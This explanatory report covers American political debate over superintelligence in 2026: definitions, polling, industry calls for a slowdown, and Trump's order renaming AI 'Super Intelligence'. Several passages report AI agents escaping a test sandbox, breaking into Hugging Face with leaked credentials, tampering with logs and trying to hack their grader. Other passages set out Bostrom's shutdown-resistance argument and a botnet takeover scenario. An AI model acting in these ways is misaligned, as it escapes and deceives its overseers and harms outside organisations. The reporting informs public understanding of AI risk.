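# American attitudes toward superintelligence: the public, politicians and commentators

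## What does "superintelligence" mean in American politics?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would surpass the best human minds in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word its best-known definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and for most of the next decade mainly philosophers and technologists used it. By late 2026 American politicians were arguing about superintelligence in Congress, on the campaign trail and in talks with China. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the federal government's own writing, as the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The word can therefore now mean either the hypothetical technology or AI in general, depending on the speaker.

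### The basic terms

A superintelligence would differ from a very good specialised program in its breadth. Chess programs have beaten every human player for years, but nobody calls them superintelligent, because they can only play chess. A single system that designed better drugs than the best chemists, wrote better briefs than the best trial lawyers, and outperformed the best experts in many other fields would fit the definition. When Trump first suggested his new name, Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) carried the objection that the term already described hypothetical machines that exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

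Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is less advanced than superintelligence: it means AI that can do most mental work about as well as people can. An employer could assign such a system to bookkeeping one month and insurance claims the next, with roughly the instruction a competent new hire would need. Pollsters do not always use these names. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that coordinated a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, asked Americans about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The institute presents these as the kinds of system often called AGI and superintelligence. The terms match only loosely, since "expert-level" suggests something rather better than an ordinary worker.

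Recursive self-improvement means AI doing the research needed to build better AI, which may then do the same. Suppose a model finds a cheaper way to train models, its owner uses that method to train a successor, and the successor finds an even better method. If each round takes less time than the last, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. It could also be long if the easy improvements run out or experiments have to wait for scarce computer chips. People who agree on what AI can do today may still differ by decades on when superintelligence will arrive because they expect this loop to run at different speeds.

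A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos was an example in June 2026, when Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) described a White House still considering rules for "cutting-edge AI models". The term is relative, so a model drops off the frontier when better ones overtake it. A law on frontier models applies to products that companies are already building and selling, while a ban on superintelligence applies to something that nobody has yet made.

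### One word, three meanings

Safety researchers mostly use "superintelligence" for the hypothetical mind, as when they warn of future systems that could escape human oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar use the word in much the same way in the bill they introduced in September 2026, which would ban superintelligence and systems whose traits could lead to it.

Company heads often use "superintelligence" to name a product goal. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out a vision of "personal superintelligence" on 30 July 2025, fourteen months before Trump's order, and was still describing the company's aims that way on an earnings call in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026). The labs that build the most capable systems now describe superintelligence as their goal, as Zinner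 (2026) notes in *What Does It Mean to Be Super?*, a history of the word "super". The system these companies want to build may be the same one that researchers fear. But a company that sets its own goal can decide what counts as reaching it, and a "personal" superintelligence sounds more like a service for customers than a mind superior to theirs.

Since September 2026, the word has had a third use, as a label for AI that already exists. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, calls data centres "super intelligence factories" (Lawler, 2026, *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*). Those data centres run today's chatbots and image generators. Trump's order also applies the term to existing AI, because it adopts the definition of artificial intelligence already in federal law, which is broad enough to cover spam filters. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*,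 by the law firm Wiley Rein (2026), concludes that the order changes the government's terminology but not the range of technologies the law covers.

Because "superintelligence" has three meanings, people can agree on a sentence about it while wanting different policies. A federal official who follows the new usage might agree that "superintelligence needs strict rules" and have in mind rules for hiring software or for chatbots that talk to children. A safety researcher who agrees with the same sentence might want the government to ban certain training runs. They would probably discover how much they disagreed only when someone proposed a bill. The different meanings can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) quotes Trump telling the General Assembly that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", while supporters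 of the Sanders-Casar bill want to outlaw superintelligence. Part of this conflict is real, because Trump also promised to encourage the technology and rejected global control of it. But part of it is only verbal, since a country could win at today's AI without ever building a superintelligence.

On the day of the order, leaders from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Some of these companies had used the word for years to mean a future machine, while Huang was using it for buildings full of existing chips. The signatures are therefore very weak evidence of whether any of them thinks superintelligence is coming or should come. Several company representatives told Lawler that they would say "SI" when meeting the president or working with the federal government, and others did not expect the term to spread beyond such settings.

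Political pressure makes the word's meaning even less clear. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House regarded anyone who kept using the old term as "THE ENEMY". Siegler (2026), in *SIgh*, a column on the technology business, argues that saying "super intelligence" has since become a test of loyalty, and that executives say it to stay in favour, whatever they believe about the machines. Siegler is inferring their motives, and the explanation does not fit everyone. Zuckerberg was already using the term, and the chief executives of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft went on saying "AI" on their October earnings calls. Still, that possibility is a good reason not to count an executive's use of "super intelligence" in late 2026 as a forecast.

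Spelling helps somewhat to distinguish the two meanings. The government's name is two capitalised words, Super Intelligence, or SI for short, while the older term for the hypothetical mind is one lower-case word. But the two sound identical in speech, and the press mixes them freely. For example, the headline of Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (2026) uses the single word for the new label. A better test is whether the speaker is describing something that exists, though this can be hard to tell. When Thorne (2026), a writer on language, put the question to ChatGPT for the post *Intelligence(s) rebranded*, it replied that "SI" can make a prediction about the future sound like a description of an existing reality.

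Some critics reject the whole vocabulary. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) traces the problem to 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from the rival field of cybernetics. His colleague Marvin Minsky later called "intelligence" a suitcase word, into which people pack reasoning, perception, learning, planning and self-awareness as if they were a single thing. Sinha argues that talk of superintelligent entities repeats this confusion and draws lawmakers' attention to imagined minds and away from the software in front of them. The criticism applies to anyone who concludes that a system has a mind with wishes of its own because it performs well. It applies less to a definition based on performance alone, since people can test whether a machine designs better drugs than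 chemists do without settling whether it thinks. Minsky's point still leaves one difficulty, because "nearly every field" is a vague phrase and two careful people could watch the same system and disagree about whether it met that standard.

### What AI could do by December 2026

By December 2026 AI outdid the best people at some kinds of mental work but still made mistakes that a careful clerk would avoid. The strongest models worked as agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps without a person directing each one. They often finished software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, they wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies, and in the autumn of 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. In June 2026 Axios reported that models like Mythos were revealing "shocking cybersecurity vulnerabilities". In July, agents that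 OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and used leaked credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They also tampered with execution logs, the records of what a program has done, as Sinha recounted in September 2026. The same essay also described language models that invented court cases and historical dates. Whether all this counted as AGI depended on how strictly one read "most mental work". It was not superintelligence, because no system beat the best humans in nearly every field. Recursive self-improvement had not become a closed loop either, because people still ran the research at the leading companies, although AI did a growing share of it.

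### Elites, the public and four separate attitudes

Scholars of public opinion use "elite" for people whose position lets them shape policy or what everyone else hears about it. In this debate, the elite includes elected officials, their appointees, and the heads of the AI companies, who have a financial stake in the outcome. It also includes researchers. Some are famous, like the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics. Others were unknown until they spoke up, like Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Commentators are also part of the elite, including journalists, columnists, and advocacy organisations that publish polls and open letters. Some people fit more than one of these categories, such as Elon Musk, who runs several companies and is also a frequent commentator.

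The public does not always adopt the terms elites use. Lawler reports that in the week of Trump's order, a YouGov poll found that 53% of Americans thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term, while 9% preferred "super intelligence". So most people who answer a poll about "AI" are probably thinking of the technology they already know, unless the pollster tells them otherwise.

Elites and pollsters tend to conflate four attitudes toward superintelligence: believing that someone will likely build it eventually, believing that it is near, fearing it, and wanting it stopped. Anyone who expects superintelligence within five years must also think it likely, but otherwise people can hold any of these attitudes without the others, and polls show that some do.

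The Future of Life Institute survey shows a gap between expecting superhuman AI soon and wanting it held back. It questioned 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, after giving them short descriptions of the terms. Of these, 49% expected superhuman AI within five years, while 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should develop it at all. At least 15% of the sample therefore wanted it held back without expecting it within five years. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its descriptions may have influenced the answers, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The 64% also combines people who want a pause that proof of safety could end with people who want a permanent ban.

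People who fear AI also don't necessarily want to stop its development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but that Americans wanted development slowed, not stopped. People also fear different things about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting on the results, said that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Someone who mainly fears scammers using cloned voices has a grievance against AI but perhaps no opinion about superintelligence.

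Elites combine beliefs about superintelligence with policy positions in stranger ways. Stan reports that Hinton told senators in September 2026 that Congress had about a year to act, but that warning alone leaves open what Congress should do. Some people make the race argument, that superintelligence is near and dangerous but the United States should build it quickly because China will otherwise do so. Sinha doubts the whole idea of rogue synthetic minds but still wants effective regulation of existing tools. Someone could even think superintelligence unlikely and consistently want a ban, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down, because a small chance of total loss may be enough to justify one.

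## How did superintelligence become a subject of national politics?

For about fifty years, hardly anyone except mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers was interested in superintelligence. Technology founders took up the idea around 2014, and scientists and company heads brought it to Congress in 2023. In September 2026, the heads of three leading AI companies backed a slowdown in AI development, and within a day the president and both parties' leaders in the House of Representatives had responded.

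### From I. J. Good to the Senate, 1965 to 2023

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published a paper called "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". By "ultraintelligent" he meant roughly what "superintelligent" means now. Because designing machines is intellectual work, he expected such a machine to begin recursive self-improvement, which he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", so long as it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. Good favoured building one, and his paper opened by saying that human survival depended on it, but by 1998 he suspected that it would lead to human extinction instead.

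Bostrom's 2014 book treated docility, which Good had mentioned only in passing, as the main problem. Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal and would not necessarily care about people. He also argued that nearly every goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off. A superintelligence with a badly chosen goal could therefore destroy humanity without any malice. Many AI researchers thought this was far too remote to worry about. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

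Some technology founders took the argument more seriously. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That December the two men and several others founded OpenAI to build advanced AI, on the theory that it would be safer if careful people built it. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 on a similar theory. Musk also warned a meeting of state governors in 2017 that AI threatened the existence of civilisation, but no federal law followed.

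OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, giving politicians an AI system they could try for themselves. On 16 May 2023 Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read him his 2015 sentence about superintelligence, then suggested that he might have meant the effect on jobs. Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, told the senators that job losses were not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then said he feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

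Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, who had just left Google to talk freely about the risks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, which probably helped it attract people who would have disagreed about one. Congress held more hearings but passed no law on frontier models. President Joe Biden ordered the developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

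### Superintelligence becomes a company goal

OpenAI at first used the word "superintelligence" mainly in warnings. In July 2023 it set up a team to work out how people could control a superintelligence, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team ten months later. Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led the team, left and started Safe Superintelligence, a firm whose only planned product was a safe superintelligence. Meanwhile Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former member of the team, argued that the United States had to build superintelligence before China did, and a congressional commission proposed a "Manhattan Project" for AGI.

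Altman's essays show the change most clearly. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might arrive "in a few thousand days". In January 2025 he said that OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence, and by June he was calling OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". Ten years earlier he had called much the same technology the greatest threat to humanity. The June essay still listed controlling such systems as a problem to solve first, but now as part of a company's plan to build them.

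Mark Zuckerberg went further in using "superintelligence" as a brand when he created Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June 2025. He recruited researchers with pay packages that reportedly reached $100 million or more. This made the subject easier to campaign on, because opponents could now point to named companies that were spending billions of dollars to build superintelligence. In 2014, they were arguing with a philosopher about a thought experiment.

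The Future of Life Institute did so on 22 October 2025, when it published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement asks for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Hinton signed again, as did Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI scientist. Other signatories included:

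- Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple
- Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Barack Obama
- Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck
- Prince Harry and his wife Meghan

The heads of the leading AI companies had signed the 2023 statement, which said that extinction was worth preventing. They didn't sign the new one, which asked the government to forbid what several of them had just announced as their goal. The new statement's conditions for ending the prohibition are also vague. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would show that a machine was controllable before building it, so the prohibition could end in a few years or never. Still, both Bannon and Rice signed it, and no earlier statement about superintelligence had united people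 so far apart in politics.

### The turn of 2026

In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay on AI's dangers. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted his view that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023", though he also criticised the "doomerism" of the earlier debate. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared American political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He later said that at that point he had not yet decided that the companies should slow down.

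In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation in late August, and other companies, including Anthropic, reported similar but less severe cases. These were the first widely known cases of AI agents attacking outside organisations without being asked to. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

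On Saturday 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gave two reasons for his change of mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a fanatical group, sacrificing themselves for its success and trying to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This forecast assumes that agents will become much more capable but still behave as badly as the ones in July. He wanted more time for safety research because it could make them behave better.

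Amodei had thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. By 2026, he argued, the models were capable enough to misbehave in instructive ways, so an extra year or two would be useful. He proposed that:

1. each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees;
2. companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult;
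3. democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei also wrote that "pacing" did not mean halting training, so he was asking for much less than the October 2025 statement had.

His competitors agreed the same day. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. OpenAI had already delayed its Astra model that week to strengthen its safeguards.

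By Sunday, politicians had to respond. Trump blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of "things that won't happen", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, wanted a meeting with industry leaders but no panic. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited the chief executives when he asked for action to slow development. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, replied that the companies set the pace themselves and could simply agree not to build superintelligence.

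Sacks had a point, since in September Anthropic had not promised to slow down. Amodei answers that a company that slows down alone may just lose ground to its rivals, and that the companies cannot legally make some of the necessary agreements without the government. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objected from the other direction. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition made the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by the companies could help whoever was already ahead. This is a reason for someone else to write the rules, but it doesn't show that Amodei was wrong about the danger.

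On Tuesday 15 September Sanders and Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which the Future of Life Institute organised. Sanders called regulation of AI "as American as apple pie", and Bannon said that citizens would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". They disagreed about China. Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Other speakers had different concerns, and those attending included clergy, actors and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). The event is good evidence of a broad alliance against the AI companies, though its members may not all have been thinking about superintelligence.

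Hinton met senators the next day at a private briefing that Sanders had arranged. It was not a formal hearing, so the public knows of it mainly through what Hinton told reporters. Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* that Hinton warned on his way out that perhaps a year remained in which to set limits. Hinton also said that experts had once expected superintelligence in 30 to 50 years and later in 10 or 20, but that many researchers now expected it in just a few, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Hinton'dan yapay zeka uyarısı*. Right after citing these forecasts, he added that it might be a year but not much more, which could refer either to the deadline for safeguards or to the arrival of superintelligence. Either way, this was his own judgement, and the forecasts he cited show that experts had changed their minds without establishing that their latest estimate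 was correct.

Even so, when one senator tried that week to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, a single objection from a fellow Republican blocked the attempt. Hinton doubted that such a "kill switch" would work in the long run (The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI*, 2026). A week later Sanders and Casar published their bill to ban superintelligence.

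### Why did it happen in September?

Four common explanations are the incidents, the growing abilities of AI, the warnings from insiders, and organised campaigning. Some fit the dates better than others.

The incidents are a plausible cause of the calls for a slowdown, although the July break-in came about two months earlier. METR's findings came out in late August, and Sanders and Casar announced their plan for a ban in the first days of September. Altman wrote on 12 September that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks" (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Sanders' briefing included Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face case. But the incidents can't explain everything Sanders did, because in June he had already introduced a bill to tax AI companies' stock and put the proceeds in a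 public fund (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Growing capability explains less about the timing. Amodei's June essay said that in four years AI had already gone from barely writing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Politicians could see much of this progress for themselves, yet he complained that they had hardly reacted. The acceleration he described in September fits the dates better, but it happened largely inside the companies, and most members of Congress could learn of it only from the people who worked there. Growing capability also made the incidents possible, since the models of 2023 could not have carried out such attacks.

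Insiders' warnings explain why so many people responded at once. Johnson, Jeffries and Sacks all answered the chief executives within a day or so. But the warnings did not start the political activity. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) reported the plans for Hinton's visit on 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay. Insiders had also warned of extinction in May 2023, and Amodei had warned of danger in January 2026, with much less effect. The September warnings differed because the companies had a real event to point to and their leaders were asking to be slowed down, apparently against their own interests.

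Campaigning had gone on for years before the sudden change, so it does not explain the timing, but it did prepare the alliance that appeared in September. The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in 2023, its Statement on Superintelligence in 2025 and 33 "pro-human" principles in March 2026. Its all-day conference, with speakers from both ends of politics, came three days after Amodei published and must have taken longer than that to arrange. Bannon had signed the institute's statement eleven months earlier. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was also on the list for the Senate briefing.

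The timing of the midterms may matter as much as any of these causes. They were seven weeks away, and voters in both parties were angry about data centres, electricity bills and water. A few days before Amodei's essay, Obama had urged Democrats to make AI a campaign issue. Politicians therefore had reasons to talk about AI that had nothing to do with superintelligence. Several of these causes fall within the same two weeks, so it is impossible to separate them completely by date. Most likely, the incidents gave people who were already campaigning a concrete case, and the chief executives then made it very hard for anyone in Washington to ignore.

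### Amodei's second essay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had slowed down slightly by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei presented this as a first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

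*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed a law to Congress. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, limit the speed of recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier as a whole. Federal rules would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. This was more specific than Amodei's request in September, when he had asked companies and governments in general terms to coordinate.

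The delay partly answers Sacks, since Anthropic gave up some time without waiting for its rivals. It also came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors would be watching for signs that it was falling behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that is long by commercial standards may still do little for safety. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough.

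Lifland and Amodei disagree about how long it would take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that careful developers can make the risks very small. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argued that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. Lifland therefore wanted the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

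## Why did the Trump administration rename AI "Super Intelligence"?

On 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, Trump told the UN General Assembly that American government documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now call AI "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. Stan could find no official transcript that day, and news outlets transcribed parts of the speech differently. A week after the speech, Trump signed an executive order that made the name official.

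### The executive order

In the order, Trump argues that a name from the 1950s no longer fits today's systems. He writes that they do more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence, and that they increasingly "amplify human ingenuity" in science, medicine and almost everything else. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the passage at length.

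Trump asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and the first won 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The order cites no other consultation, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The poll had no option to keep the old name, and Trump's followers are not representative of the country.

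The order applies to letters, public statements, websites, reports, policy documents and any other non-statutory text that executive agencies write from now on. Agencies must also "not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms where the rule applies. Existing laws, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. The order sets no date for the switch. *The government stops saying AI* (2026), Inside the Suits' running log of the change, points out that an agency whose website still says "AI" has therefore not broken the order.

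The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days to propose wording for a law that would define Super Intelligence. According to *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's guide for lawyers and privacy officers, the proposal must also cover possible changes to existing laws that mention AI and any further steps the president should take. Only Congress can change the statutes. The 60 days ended on 28 November, but it is unclear whether Kratsios met the deadline, since he was to send the draft to the president and could have done so without the public seeing it.

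### Why a spam filter counts as Super Intelligence

Until Congress acts, the order defines Super Intelligence as whatever section 9401(3) of title 15 of the United States Code already calls artificial intelligence. That definition, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* reproduces, has several parts. An ordinary email spam filter satisfies all of them:

| What the statute requires | How a spam filter does it |
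|---|---|
| A "machine-based system" | It is a program on a mail server. |
| "Human-defined objectives" | Its makers want junk kept out of the inbox. |
| "Predictions, recommendations or decisions" | It estimates how likely each message is to be junk. |
| Influence on "real or virtual environments" | It moves suspect messages to another folder. |
| Perceiving an environment | It reads the text and sender of each message. |
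| Turning perceptions into a model by automated analysis | It learns from labelled examples which features junk tends to have. |
| Using the model to formulate options | It scores a new message and picks a folder. |

A filter that only checked senders against a hand-typed list might fail the sixth test, but most modern filters learn from examples. Banks' fraud detectors and software that recommends films also qualify for the same reason.

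The statute's definition sets no minimum standard of performance, unlike the older sense of "superintelligence", so under the order even a spam filter that misses half of all spam counts as Super Intelligence.

The statute's definition might even describe a spam filter better than a real superintelligence. It describes systems that work towards objectives people have set, while safety researchers worry most about a machine that pursues objectives of its own. A lawyer could reply that such a machine would still be able to follow human objectives, and that the definition depends only on what a system can do. But Congress wrote the definition to cover a broad class of software, and nobody would have chosen this wording to describe the superintelligence Bostrom wrote about.

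In January 2025, his first month back in office, Trump signed an order on American AI dominance that gave "artificial intelligence" the meaning in section 9401(3) (Federal Register, 2025). Twenty months later, his administration used the same definition for "Super Intelligence".

### Accuracy, regulation or branding?

Trump explained the change by calling the new name a "much more accurate term" at the UN, and he repeated the claim on 4 December. Some people in the industry partly agree. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Giella that the name reflects an ongoing shift from specialised programs to more versatile ones. Others told Terrill that the term was more aspirational than accurate (*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

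"Artificial" can suggest a fake, as it does with flowers, though an artificial heart really does pump blood. The larger problem with this explanation is that Trump's reasons are all about "today's frontier systems", while the order's definition takes in every system that federal law already covered, including many that nobody would call super. If accuracy had been the main aim, he could have kept "AI" for the general class and reserved the new name for the strongest models, which Kratsios could still propose.

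A second explanation is that Trump chose the name to signal his opposition to regulation. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar, whom Stan cites, argued that the real message of the UN speech was that Trump did not want anyone to regulate the technology, at home or abroad. This fits Trump's rejection of global control of AI in the same speech. The next day, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could hold back innovation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

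But "super intelligence" is an odd choice for calming people down, because writers who feared the technology have for decades used nearly the same word for a machine that might kill everyone. In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that Trump has entered an old dispute between people who associate the word with abundance and people who associate it with extinction. The name could still help opponents of regulation. If the government calls every chatbot Super Intelligence, a bill to ban superintelligence starts to sound like a bill to ban chatbots. Nothing Trump has said shows that he planned this.

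The third explanation is that Trump likes renaming things. Stanciuc notes that Trump had already renamed a gulf and a lake, and Giella compares the order to those that produced the Gulf of America and the Department of War. This explains the speed and the limited consultation better than the other two explanations. It also fits what Trump did on 27 October, when he asked when *The Wall Street Journal* would switch to the new term and promised to ban "AI" soon from "all relevant documents, and everything else". EconoTimes' *Trump Pledges to Ban ‘AI’ Term, While Existing Order Covers Federal Agencies* (2026) observed that this left open whether he meant to go beyond the federal government.

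Trump may have had all three motives. Branding was probably the main reason for choosing a new name, and his opposition to regulation explains much of what he said when he announced it. The argument from accuracy is the weakest, at least until someone narrows the definition.

### The company accord

Trump signed the order after a White House meeting with technology executives, who signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" the same day (Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, and the heads of the other five companies signed for theirs. Trump posted two pages of a document with their signatures next to his. These pages more likely came from the accord than from the executive order, which needs only the president's signature, though Stanciuc took them for part of the order.

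In the accord, companies promise to regulate themselves. Deadline reported that Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests that a company could break it without being fined or sued, though it might lose favour with the White House. Inside the Suits found no text of the accord on the White House website by the evening of 5 October, which made it hard for outsiders to check what the companies had promised.

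*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks had given a similar answer two weeks earlier, saying that the companies could restrain themselves. Amodei had asked for government help with agreements, which a moral promise does not provide.

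On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders would include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's head of research, and its members would include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Giella calls it the Super Intelligence Task Force and credits it with guidance the Justice Department recently published on how companies should comply with the law when they use AI, but the task force behind that guidance may be a separate body with a similar name.

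### Who uses the new name?

On 30 September, within a day of Trump's order, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". Giella writes that this directly contradicts Trump's order. The two orders use opposing terms but don't conflict legally, because Trump's binds only federal agencies and Newsom's binds only California's.

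Having two names creates difficulty for people who deal with both the federal and state governments. Dickey expects organisations to see "SI" in federal material while "AI" remains in state laws, contracts and their own policies. A software firm might describe one hiring tool as SI in a federal bid and as AI in its California paperwork. Its lawyers would then have to make sure that nobody thought these were two products, or assumed that the terms would always cover the same things. The terms match now only because the order uses the old definition, and a new statute could define them differently.

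Congress is not bound either. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wrote on 1 December that from 2027 Congress would not call AI "SI". He made an exception for frontier language models that have met "the high bar of super intelligence" or come close to it. So he was defending the older meaning of "super intelligence" as well as the name "AI". By his standard, some existing models might qualify, depending on what counts as close, but simpler AI such as spam filters would not.

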